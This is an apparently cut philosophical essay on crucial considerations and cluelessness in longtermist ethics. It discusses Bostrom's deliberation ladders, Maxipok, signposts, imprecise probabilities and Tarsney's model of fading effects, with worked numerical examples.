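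Finally, Bostrom suggests that new considerations keep appearing because people recently discovered some key tools of inquiry and have not yet exhausted them. If he is right, discoveries should come in a burst and then become rarer, which a historician could check by dating the arguments. The nanotechnology ladder is weak evidence against him. In 1986, 28 years before his talk, Drexler published versions of the arguments about inevitability, keeping a lead, and alienating scientists. A defender could answer that 1986 is recent by the standards of moral philosophy.

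A simpler explanation, which Bostrom did not list, is that utilitarians cannot ignore any consequence. A citizen who votes out of duty can stop at the first step, and so can a vegan who believes that killing animals is wrong whatever the effects. A utilitarian has to count the value of their own time, the opinions of their friends and the fate of wild animals, so there is always another effect to consider. This explains why new arguments keep appearing, but not how often they reverse the verdict.

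### Two illustrative models

The two models below are illustrations with invented numbers, and neither is an estimate of how real arguments behave.

In the first, *m* arguments about a subgoal remain to be found, and each has the same probability *p* of reversing the verdict, independently of the others. Two reversals cancel out, so the present verdict matches the final one whenever the number of reversals is even. The probability of that is

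(1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*m*) / 2.

Suppose that three arguments remain and that each has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict. The formula gives

(1 + 0.6³) / 2 = (1 + 0.216) / 2 = 0.608, or about 61%.

A direct count gives the same answer. The chance of no reversals is 0.8³ = 0.512, the chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and these add up to 0.608.

Each argument will probably not reverse the verdict, but three together reduce confidence in it to not much better than a coin toss. With ten arguments left, confidence falls to 50.3%, so the present verdict gives almost no information about the final one. This is one way to arrive at cluelessness. If only one argument remains and *p*, the chance that it reverses the verdict, is above one half, the present verdict is more likely wrong than right, and a person who believes this should already have switched.

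Researchers can't estimate *p* from a ladder. Bostrom chose the nanotechnology example because it keeps reversing, so the fact that all six arguments after the first reverse the verdict is weak evidence that *p* is close to 1. To estimate *p*, a researcher would need a record of every argument that people considered about a subgoal, including those that left the verdict unchanged. The model also treats a slightly wrong verdict the same as a disastrously wrong one.

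The second model is about size. Each argument adds a positive or negative amount to the value of the subgoal, and the verdict is the sign of the running total. Suppose that people find arguments worth 1, −2, 4 and −8, in that order. The totals are

1, −1, 3, −5.

The verdict changes every time, because each new argument outweighs the total so far. If people had found the same arguments in order of importance, starting with −8, the totals would have been

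−8, −4, −6, −5,

and the verdict would never have changed.

The second argument can reverse the first only if it is larger, so a ladder never begins with its most important argument. Later arguments don't have to keep growing. Arguments worth 1, −1.5, 0.75 and −0.375 give totals of 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, so each new one still reverses the verdict. But as the totals shrink towards zero, it matters less which verdict is right, and new arguments soon change the value too little to count as crucial. If a ladder continues and its reversals stay large, people are still finding important arguments late, rather than in order of importance. They should then look directly for the largest effects instead of answering the latest argument.

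Umbrello and Baum treated nanotechnology in roughly this way. They wrote its total value as a sum,

*V* = *G* + *ε* + *M* + *Σ* + *A* + *S* + *X*,

where the terms stand for its effects on general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel, and everything else, including effects that nobody has thought of. They considered these too uncertain to put numbers on, so they judged only whether each was probably good or bad and roughly how large it might be. They came out tentatively in favour of nanotechnology, mainly because it might make solar power and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air very cheap. They also warned that the answer would turn negative if the risks from rogue groups or AI proved large enough. Solar panels have become much cheaper since 2018 without any such technology, which probably weakens their case.

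Their verdict doesn't swing back and forth, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. People can still disagree about which effects are largest, but further research could narrow that disagreement. However, Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that their equation leaves out interactions between the terms, and some of the arguments on Bostrom's ladders are interactions. For instance, the reason for funding the responsible side to get ahead disappears if that side is already safely ahead. In the voting ladder, the enormous stakes of an election matter little if a vote carries almost no information about who the better candidate is. The total is then so close to zero that even the opinion of a few friends can decide the matter.

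## Deciding what to do while further reversals are possible

Someone who has been through several reversals still has to act, and doing nothing also has consequences. Bostrom's comparison with chess suggests a way to do it. When a chess program has to stop calculating, it applies an evaluation function, a simple formula that gives each position a score. One of Bostrom's slides shows a typical formula:

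score = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × centre control) + …

Material is the value of the pieces left on the board, mobility is how freely they can move, and each *c* is a weight. The program chooses the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent replies well. A high score is useful because positions with high scores usually lead to wins, but it is not the goal, since a player can be ahead on every term and still lose.

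Chess masters set an evaluation function's weights from long experience, or a program learns them, and in both cases the weights can be tested against the results of finished games. The main weakness of the chess analogy is that nobody has observed a civilisation through to its end, so an evaluation function for the long-term future has to rest on argument instead.

### Maxipok as an evaluation function

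Bostrom proposed Maxipok as a rough evaluation function for a utilitarian. He reasoned that humanity can stay near its present level of technology for a while, but the longer the period, the more likely it is to leave that level, either by going extinct or by reaching mature technology and settling space. Both outcomes tend to last, because an extinct species stays extinct and a civilisation spread across many galaxies would probably keep going. If nearly all the value lies in the second outcome, a utilitarian can ask which outcome humanity is likely to reach instead of trying to calculate the whole future.

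Maxipok therefore depends on facts about the world, and Bostrom called it a compromise between assuming little and giving usable advice. He named one exception. If there were a large risk of a future far worse than extinction, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to avoid that future.

*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a less extreme exception. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without it is worth 100, the two options are worth

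0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government, and
1.00 × 95 = 95 with it.

Maxipok favours the world government, which is the worse option. The rule would be safe if every likely future were either very good or nearly worthless, since no choice could then make a good future 5% worse. Bostrom has conceded that existential risk is a less useful concept if futures vary continuously in value. The essay argues that they may well vary this way, for instance because groups with different values could divide the resources of space.

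### Signposts

A person who accepts Maxipok still has to work out which actions to take. For example, a finance minister who wants to minimise existential risk has to decide whether to subsidise microchips. Bostrom therefore suggested that the probability of an acceptable outcome depends on more concrete factors, including wisdom, international coordination and the order in which technologies arrive.

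Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. This does not require blocking any technology forever. The argument that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology is one application. The principle is harder to apply when the same technology could both raise and reduce risk. Bostrom thought that synthetic biology looked bad overall, but it might also help to enhance human intelligence, which he wanted to happen faster.

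To get oriented among such questions, he looked for signposts. A signpost is a quantity that people can see their actions affecting, which he called being "visible from afar". They must also have strong reason to trust their judgment of whether more of it is good or bad. It is difficult to find a quantity that meets both conditions. Utilitarians agree that more expected value is better, but "maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because it doesn't help a donor choose between two grants. "Maximise the number of people in this room" has the opposite fault. Anyone can count the people and think of ways to attract more, but it is very hard to tell whether a fuller room is better for the world.

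Bostrom's twelve tentative signposts included the speed of progress in computer hardware. It is easy to see that a subsidy for chip research would speed this up. His best guess was that slower progress would be better, because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They would also lower the skill needed to build it, so a team with enormous computing power might succeed without fully understanding what it was doing. He did not consider this argument conclusive.

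*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) complicates the hardware example by listing ways a pause in AI development could backfire. In one, chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and is more dangerous than if it had advanced steadily. This supports the view that fast hardware progress can be harmful. But it also means that slowing AI, which Bostrom favoured in 2014, could do harm if hardware does not slow down too. Following only one of these two signposts can therefore be a mistake even if both are correct.

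Whether faster hardware progress is good or bad also depends on whose interests count. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He finds that, on many assumptions, they would do best if developers reached advanced AI quickly and then paused briefly before deploying it fully. By that standard, faster chips might be good. His 2014 assessment of hardware progress was for a utilitarian who also counts everyone who might live later.

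Signposts can help with small decisions too, such as the one about the Oxford secretary's mailing list. The secretary cannot trace the effects of a few saved minutes through the centuries. But the list slightly speeds up AI, a signpost with a negative sign, and slightly raises economic growth, whose sign Bostrom found very difficult to determine. The signposts therefore give a weak reason to avoid the list. They do not measure how much it matters, because Bostrom deliberately set aside leverage, meaning how much good an action can do compared with the alternatives. One mailing list probably changes when advanced AI arrives by less than anyone could measure. The same signs would matter much more to someone deciding whether to finance a chip factory.

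### Waiting and searching

New arguments can also overturn signposts. Bostrom said he had no crisp answer for people who suspect that crucial considerations are still missing, but he made six suggestions, which he described in his slides as partial remedies.

One approach is to avoid acting hastily, particularly when the action can't be undone. Waiting, like the donor's study, may reveal a hidden risk before the money is spent. The advice therefore assumes that people will learn something useful while they wait, and that waiting does little harm.

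But waiting can also be irrevocable. In 2026 Bostrom compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model of timing, which counts only existing people, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and so does very slow progress, because waiting gains little. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer delay. But a badly run pause could make things worse, for example by shifting the work to less scrupulous developers.

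Bostrom also recommends investing in more analysis to find the missing considerations, which he gave as the reason for his own work. This assumes that researchers can find enough of them in time for somebody to act. In the simple model of reversals, with ten undiscovered arguments that each have a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, the present verdict has a 50.3% chance of matching the final one. After researchers find one argument, nine remain, and the probability becomes

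(1 + 0.6⁹) / 2 = 0.505, or 50.5%.

Finding the last argument would raise it from 80% to 100%. Most of the benefit comes at the end of the search, and nobody knows when that will be. Bostrom gave no rule for when to stop, so a research institute could use this reasoning to justify more funding indefinitely. The prospects are better if some arguments matter far more than others and researchers can find those first.

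### Shrinking apparent changes in value

When a new argument tempts a utilitarian to change plans radically, Bostrom advises changing the estimate by less than the argument seems to require, because new crucial considerations turn up every once in a while. His slides connect this advice with quiescence search, a technique that chess programs use to avoid scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. If a program scored the position just after a queen captured a pawn, it would count the pawn as a gain even if the opponent could capture the queen on the next move.

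Here is how shrinking works in numbers. A programme has an estimated value of +100, and a new argument appears to lower it to −300. But half of the similar arguments in the past later turned out to be wrong. If this one is wrong too, the value goes back to +100. The estimate should therefore be

0.5 × (−300) + 0.5 × 100 = −100.

The programme still looks harmful, but the estimate has fallen by 200 rather than 400. If 90% of such arguments had failed, the estimate would be 0.1 × (−300) + 0.9 × 100 = 60, and the programme should continue. The break-even point is a failure rate of 75%.

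The method's assumption that past arguments are a fair guide to the new one is the part most open to objection. Somebody has to decide which arguments count as similar. Arguments about new weapons might have failed 20% of the time, and speculative arguments by philosophers 80% of the time. A speculative argument by a philosopher about new weapons belongs to both groups. The estimate is −220 with the first rate and +20 with the second, so the choice of group determines whether the programme goes ahead. People could easily choose the group that lets them carry on as before. They might also count the same doubt twice if they had already allowed for error in arriving at −300.

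Coherence requires that people's present estimate equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might have later, and shrinking is a way to meet this basic requirement. In the example, further study is equally likely to confirm the argument, moving the estimate to −300, or to refute it, moving the estimate to +100. The average is −100. Someone who jumped straight to −300 would expect further study to raise the estimate by 200 on average, so they would already have a reason to raise it before the study.

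A coherent reasoner therefore cannot expect its estimate to rise or fall on average, though it may know which direction is more likely. The donor who saw a 5% chance of a hidden risk could be 95% confident that the study would bring good news, but bad news would move the estimate much further.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a similar rule for probabilities, under which someone unsure how much confidence the evidence justifies should take the average. If the evidence is equally likely to justify 20% or 60% confidence in a claim, they should be 40% confident. Mogensen and Thorstad note that this rule has critics.

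Real people do not meet this standard, and deliberation ladders may be a symptom of that failure. Someone whose estimate has swung between +100 and −300 six times can predict that the next argument will probably swing it back, so they should have settled on a value in between long before the sixth reversal.

### The moral parliament

The suggestions so far assume a fixed standard of value. Bostrom also wanted to allow for the chance that utilitarianism is false. He proposed that a person give each moral theory a probability and imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates discuss and bargain, and the person does what they would decide.

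For example, someone might have 60% confidence in a theory that counts future generations and 40% in one that counts only existing people. If they followed only the more probable theory, the other would never affect their actions. In the parliament, the delegates can trade. The delegates for existing people might accept a long pause before the most powerful AI systems come into use, in return for rapid medical use of weaker ones. Bostrom thought the model might not be exactly right but was unlikely to produce completely crazy recommendations.

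The model assumes that people can assign probabilities to moral theories and predict what the delegates would agree on. The outcome depends heavily on the parliament's rules, which Bostrom did not specify in the talk. Under simple majority voting, the 60% majority would win every vote and have no reason to trade. The model also helps little with ladders that depend on factual questions. Most steps of the nanotechnology ladder are claims about what will happen, so every delegate who cares about human survival would face the same reversals.

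### Nearer aims

People who despair of finding a stable view about the far future can give more weight to other things they care about. Bostrom's example is a person who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist. If the person's altruistic reasoning is stuck on a deliberation ladder, perhaps they should act on their egoistic aims until that reasoning settles. This assumes the person has several aims and that the nearer ones are easier to judge. A thoroughgoing utilitarian has no separate egoistic aim to fall back on.

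Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a version for altruists. Roughly, they set aside ("bracket") the beneficiaries for whom nobody can tell which option is better, and decide by the effects on everyone else. In their example, a donor can pay for malaria nets, which are worth 10 to a child, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Either gift might also affect future generations, who lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% with the nets, because saving lives changes the population in ways that are hard to foresee. The wish then has an expected value of

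1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6,

while the value of the nets could be anywhere from 15 down to −60. The full calculation doesn't settle the matter. If the donor brackets future generations, the nets win by 10 to 1.

Bracketing matches how most donors think, but it can produce circular rankings. Different comparisons can leave out different beneficiaries, so a donor may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The donor might then pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that the donor can avoid this by applying a suitable version of the method to whole sequences of choices. A longtermist would object more basically that future people still stand to gain or lose far more than the two children, even if nobody can tell which gift is better for them.

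### Building the capacity to deliberate

Bostrom's last suggestion is to make civilisation wiser about such questions, rather than pursue specific goals. He wants people to become more inclined to use their powers well, which matters more here than gaining new ones. A wiser generation might find the missing considerations even if the present one cannot.

This plan requires that later generations still be free to act on what they learn. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that they will be. Within our lifetimes, the arrival of very advanced AI, a permanent world government or a division of space resources could fix values and institutions more or less for good. The essay's proposals include a temporary ban on settling space and clauses that force governments to renew major treaties. These measures would allow time for better deliberation to have an effect, provided that the delay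 does not cause greater harm elsewhere.

The suggestion is also vague, because it is hard to say which reforms make a civilisation wiser rather than merely more capable. A society that reasons better may also invent dangerous technologies sooner. Bostrom thought that building this capacity was a reasonable guess at the right thing to do, but he admitted that a further crucial consideration could show it to be wrong.

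### Robust satisficing

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as an alternative to maximizing expected value. A person first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Robust satisficing can disagree with expected value. Suppose the programme is worth −300 if a new argument is right and +100 if it is wrong, and 90% of such arguments fail. Its expected value is 60, so a person who maximises expected value goes ahead. If the person instead distrusts the 90% figure and counts any result of at least 0 as good enough, robust satisficing favours doing nothing, because doing nothing is worth 0 in both scenarios, while the programme is good enough only if the argument is wrong.

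Analysts at the research organisation RAND use this idea to plan for problems such as climate change. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The analysts ran a computer model of the economy under 1,611 sets of assumptions and looked for policies that did nearly as well as the best alternative across many of them. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone under some conditions, such as when people have varied preferences and can learn about new technologies by adopting them.

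Mogensen and Thorstad defend choosing the policy that is good enough, rather than best, in as many cases as possible. They compare the choice to an election in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. If each voter can vote only for its favourite policy, two similar policies can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixed policy and 40% prefer a tax. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixed policy, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. If voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, those who like one version will normally approve the other too, and the tax loses. Vote splitting matters in planning because an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

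The defence requires a fixed threshold for "good enough", and the result can depend on which threshold is chosen. If the person with the doubtful programme sets it at 50 instead of 0, doing nothing fails in both scenarios and the programme passes in one, so going ahead is now the better option under the rule. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold suits global catastrophes, because a disaster is just as bad when nothing could have prevented it.

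They also worry that robust satisficing may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that a policy succeeds in "more" scenarios, an analyst has to decide how much each scenario counts. Splitting one scenario into three variants would triple its weight in a simple count. They suggest a possible reply when the analyst is comparing sets of probabilities, but find the objection harder to answer when the analyst is counting possible futures, exactly one of which will happen.

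Nobody can yet tell from experience whether the rule works over the long run, because nobody has seen the long-run results of decisions made with it. The rule also does not clearly protect against crucial considerations that nobody has thought of, because these are missing from the list of scenarios. One could argue that an option that does acceptably in every known scenario is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in an unknown one, but Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure they would endorse this.

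## Whether undiscovered considerations leave us clueless

All of these methods assume that people can tell, at least roughly, how far to trust their present verdict. A more sceptical argument denies this. It has four steps:

1. Whether an action does more good than harm depends on all its consequences, and most of these lie in the far future.
2. Considerations that nobody has found yet could reverse any present verdict about those consequences.
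3. Nobody can tell which way the missing considerations point on balance.
4. People should not act on a verdict if they cannot tell whether it would survive the missing considerations.

If all four are true, no verdict about long-term effects should guide anyone's choice. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness.

The phrase "nobody can tell" is ambiguous. It could mean that the missing considerations are equally likely to point either way, in which case they cancel out on average and the present verdict stands. Even a verdict that is barely more likely to be right than wrong is worth following if both errors are equally bad. But the phrase could also mean that no probability is justified, not even 50%. In that case the missing considerations don't cancel out, and the argument is much harder to answer.

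### Lenman's argument

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) made a related argument against consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their consequences. A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), sets out the steps. Many important actions affect which people are born, and many trivial actions lead to actions that do. All of these actions have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and the foreseeable effects are only "a drop in the ocean".

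In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who as a boy rescued another boy, who he said was Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Less dramatic actions can matter as much. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who will live a different life and have different descendants.

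The number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation, which counts against the view of the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart that such effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out exactly. If there are 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero. With a million effects it will be about 800 away, and either figure is far larger than the value of helping one old lady.

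### Simple cases

Greaves accepts that nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on, but a person who chooses by expected value does not need to know. Helping her might lead, through a chain of accidents, to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and walking on might do the same through an equally plausible chain. If the two chances are equal, they cancel out, and only the help itself affects the comparison. Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is harmless.

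Her answer relies on the principle of indifference, under which two possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover has a single colour. You have no evidence about whether it is red, so under the principle the probability of red is 1/2. But you also have no evidence favouring any one of ten possible colours, so the probability of red is also 1/10.

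Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. If you know nothing about a coin, 50% is the right probability for heads, and the statistics behind medical trials often start from a similar assumption. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction in general. But every story about helping the old lady has an exact counterpart about walking on, and she thinks people can recognise this symmetry without a formula.

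An EA Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that even genuine cluelessness would not refute consequentialism, because what matters doesn't depend on whether people can track it. This defends the theory but doesn't help a donor decide where to give.

### Complex cases

In complex cases, people have specific reasons to think that the hard-to-foresee effects of one action would tend to be better than another's, specific reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is giving away malaria nets. Charity evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but saving children also affects the size of the population. It may end up larger because the survivors have children of their own, or smaller because parents who expect their children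 to survive choose to have fewer. A larger population could strain natural resources or produce more inventions. Foreign money for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

These arguments do not mirror each other, so symmetry does not justify a probability of 50%. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires 50% whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive. Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder has the same structure, since each reversal comes from a specific argument about weapons, rivals or timing.

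*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The two kinds of case are hard to separate. Helping an old lady across a busy road makes her slightly more likely to live to ninety, and longer lives have systematic effects on public spending and on families. Someone who thinks about it long enough may find specific reasons for and against helping her, even though the case seems simple.

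Greaves also doubts how serious complex cluelessness is. People choosing a degree, deciding whether to have children or voting on going to war also face reasons on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them. Most use their judgment and are not especially troubled. Either altruists worry too much about the same predicament, or this account has missed what worries them.

### Imprecise probabilities

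Imprecise probabilities are one way to describe a complex case. A person has a set of all the probabilities that the evidence allows, instead of a single probability.

Here is an invented example. Charity A treats sick children, which is worth 10 units. It also changes the population in a way that will eventually cost 100 units with probability *p*, and otherwise gain 100. Its expected value is

10 + 100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 110 − 200*p*.

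Charity B takes children to the seaside, which is worth 2 units and, for simplicity, has no long-term effects. If the evidence allows any *p* from 40% to 60%, the value of A ranges from 30 down to −10. A is better than B if *p* is below 54% and worse if it is above, so neither charity is better across the whole range.

This differs from a tie, where a small improvement to one charity would settle the matter. If a sponsor adds 5 units to the value of A, its range becomes 35 to −5, and still neither charity is clearly better. Greaves makes a similar contrast with Buridan's ass, the animal in an old story that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. A sensible ass would pick either without regret because it would know they were equally good, whereas the donor does not know this about the two charities.

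The maximality rule permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability, so the donor may choose either charity. A stricter rule forbids any option that an alternative beats on even one admissible probability, so it would forbid both choices. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no fact about whether each choice is permissible, because this best explains why such decisions are uncomfortable.

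Mogensen applied the maximality rule to two real charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate. The Against Malaria Foundation's direct effects are much better, but Mogensen argues that the expected values depend mainly on effects in the very long run. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, as in Bostrom's calculation, raising its probability by 10⁻¹⁶ would cancel the benefit of saving one child. Nobody has evidence that could rule out such a tiny effect. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows the rule is not required to prefer either charity.

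The same reasoning applies to projects aimed directly at the far future, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims. Cluelessness therefore gives donors no impartial reason to switch from funding work on existential risk to funding work on malaria.

Mogensen admits that he relies on intuition and cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to support his conclusion. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them, takes the long term seriously and does not understate the uncertainty.

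### Unawareness

Even a donor who uses a range of probabilities has to know which possibilities they apply to. Unawareness is a more basic problem, in which people have not conceived of some possibilities and have conceived of others only vaguely. "Humanity settles other planets", for example, covers many possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that ordinary expected value is badly suited to such cases.

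*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a later summary, divides the argument into three premises. The normative premise is that preferring one action to another on impartial grounds requires some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would assign the first a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that people whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse have no such reason in either direction. The empirical premise is that our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse. Together, the premises imply that no impartial comparison of consequences justifies preferring any action to any other.

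DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly by arguing that effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reverse their conclusions, and so will probably find more. But this record of reversals, like any such list, omits the arguments that changed nothing. DiGiovanni also points out that the hypotheses people have thought of are not a random sample, since people tend to notice the ones they find interesting. Extrapolating from known considerations to unknown ones is therefore risky, even if nobody can tell the direction of the bias.

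The most common reply is that unknown considerations are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about the ones still missing, which breaks the symmetry. But a belief can be reasonable now even if new evidence would change it. For a coin of unknown bias, 50% is a reasonable probability for heads before the first toss, even though a higher figure is reasonable after that toss lands heads. DiGiovanni needs to show that the evidence is already lopsided in ways that nobody can weigh, and the point about biased samples supports this better.

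*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats people's estimates as intermediate results of an unfinished calculation, much like Bostrom's comparison with chess. This makes the predicament seem less unusual, but it gives no way to estimate how far the current result is from the final one.

It is also unclear how coarse an understanding has to be before someone should suspend judgment. Buhler (2026) raises this problem in *The Train to Arbitraryland* and argues that an impartial preference is justified in at least some contrived situations. DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. The test has a vague boundary, as many useful distinctions do. Defending that vagueness is easier than showing that every comparison between real actions depends on such choices.

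The EA Forum held a competition in August 2026 for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, because all three judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton (who co-wrote the bracketing proposal), had already written about the problem.

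### The case for precise probabilities

Greaves takes seriously the possibility that rationality requires precise probabilities. People would then settle on a number however they could and maximise expected value. In the example of the two charities, a donor who puts *p* at 53% gives to A, which is worth 4 units against 2 for B. A donor who puts *p* at 55% gives to B, because A is then worth 0. Both donors get a clear answer, though the evidence favours neither figure.

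The philosopher Adam Elga uses two bets to argue for precise probabilities. Suppose the probability of some claim could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bet 1 pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet 2 pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet by itself has an expected value of anywhere from −$5 to $10, so the maximality rule permits a person to decline each in turn and miss the certain $5.

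Mogensen counts this as a drawback. To call the person irrational, a defender of the rule has to accept that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is rational. That seems acceptable, since people can judge a plan as a whole. In any case, the argument shows only that the person should take both bets, and gives no reason to choose 53% over 55%.

Other defenders of precision argue that people who commit to exact probabilities make better predictions and decisions in practice. DiGiovanni objects that judging which decisions are "better" already requires precise probabilities or an equivalent standard. A more practical problem is that forecasters can't check their predictions about the next thousand years as they can their predictions about next year's elections.

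Some critics accept imprecise probabilities but deny that we are clueless. Elliott Thornley, who won first prize in the competition, argued that choosing randomly among actions can be better than an option that no single action beats. For example, if you may take only one of Elga's bets and you toss a fair coin to decide which, your expected gain is $2.50 whether the claim is true or false. Tossing the coin is therefore better than declining both bets on every admissible probability. If Thornley is right, imprecise probabilities can justify some preferences. Clifton objected that an action that is best on one admissible probability may be terrible on another, so being best on one is only weak support for choosing it.

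Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his suggested measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. Charity A has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20, while B is worth exactly 2, so the preference for A is

(10 − 2) / (20 + 0) = 0.4.

This captures the sense that A looks somewhat better. But Clifton doubts that anyone can say where such ranges end. If the evidence allows *p* to be as high as 70% instead of 60%, the range for A becomes 30 to −30. The measure then falls to (0 − 2) / 30, or about −0.07, so the donor should slightly prefer B.

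### Tarsney's model of fading effects

Another worry is that the effects of trying to improve the far future will not last. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) tests this worry with two simple models. The *Summary* from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford describes the comparison behind them, which is between two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which would gain an expected 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is research to prevent pandemics, in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe and making a lasting difference.

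Later events could wipe out that difference. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or a good future might have come about eventually without it. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*), and the expected value of the research is

*q* × ∫ V(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

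where *q* is the probability that the $1 million prevents the catastrophe, and V(*t*) is how much better the world is in year *t* as a result.

Some invented inputs show how the model works. Suppose that averting the catastrophe preserves 10 billion healthy lives at any one time, so V is 10¹⁰ healthy years per year, and that *q* is one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². With a constant V, the integral is V / *r*. If nullifying events happen once in a million years on average, the research is worth

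10⁻¹² × 10¹⁰ / 10⁻⁶ = 10,000 healthy years,

exactly as much as the public health programme. If they happen once in 10,000 years, it is worth only 100.

If humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows roughly as the cube of time, and the integral becomes proportional to 1/*r*⁴. Halving the rate of nullifying events then multiplies the value by 16 instead of 2.

Tarsney's conclusions are mixed. The case for longtermism looks robust if people simply maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, it depends heavily on such probabilities. The invented figures show how this happens. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nullifying events come once in 10,000 years, and a 1% chance that they come once in a billion. The research is worth 100 in the first case and 10 million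 in the second, so its expected value is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,099.

Almost all of this comes from the unlikely case. If that case were less likely and its payoff larger, the donor's situation would be close to Pascal's mugging.

The model can be used to answer the claim that long-term effects fade too quickly to matter, but not the claim that nobody knows whether they are good, because it assumes that the research makes the catastrophe less likely. If the evidence allows *q* to be anywhere from −10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹², because the research might also help someone to cause a pandemic, the first calculation gives a range of −10,000 to 10,000. Longer-lasting effects only widen the range. V could also be negative if the long-term future is bad on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that strong ignorance about whether it is bad makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective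 than some global health charities.

### Heuristics

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) discuss ordinary decisions, which may also affect the distant future. A shopper who tried to account for all of those effects might never choose, or might have to spend an absurd amount of effort choosing. To solve this problem, they separate substantive rationality, which concerns what a person chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how a person decides. The shopper can be rational in using a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the relevant information, even if it leaves out the effects that matter most.

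DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic's verdict does not justify an impartial preference unless there is reason to think the heuristic tracks total consequences. This standard is too demanding for the shopper, who wants a sensible way to buy dinner and makes no claim about what is best for the universe. The objection has more force against a foundation that chose its cause for the sake of the far future, because a rule that ignores the far future would leave out the foundation's reason for that choice.

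### Research as the response

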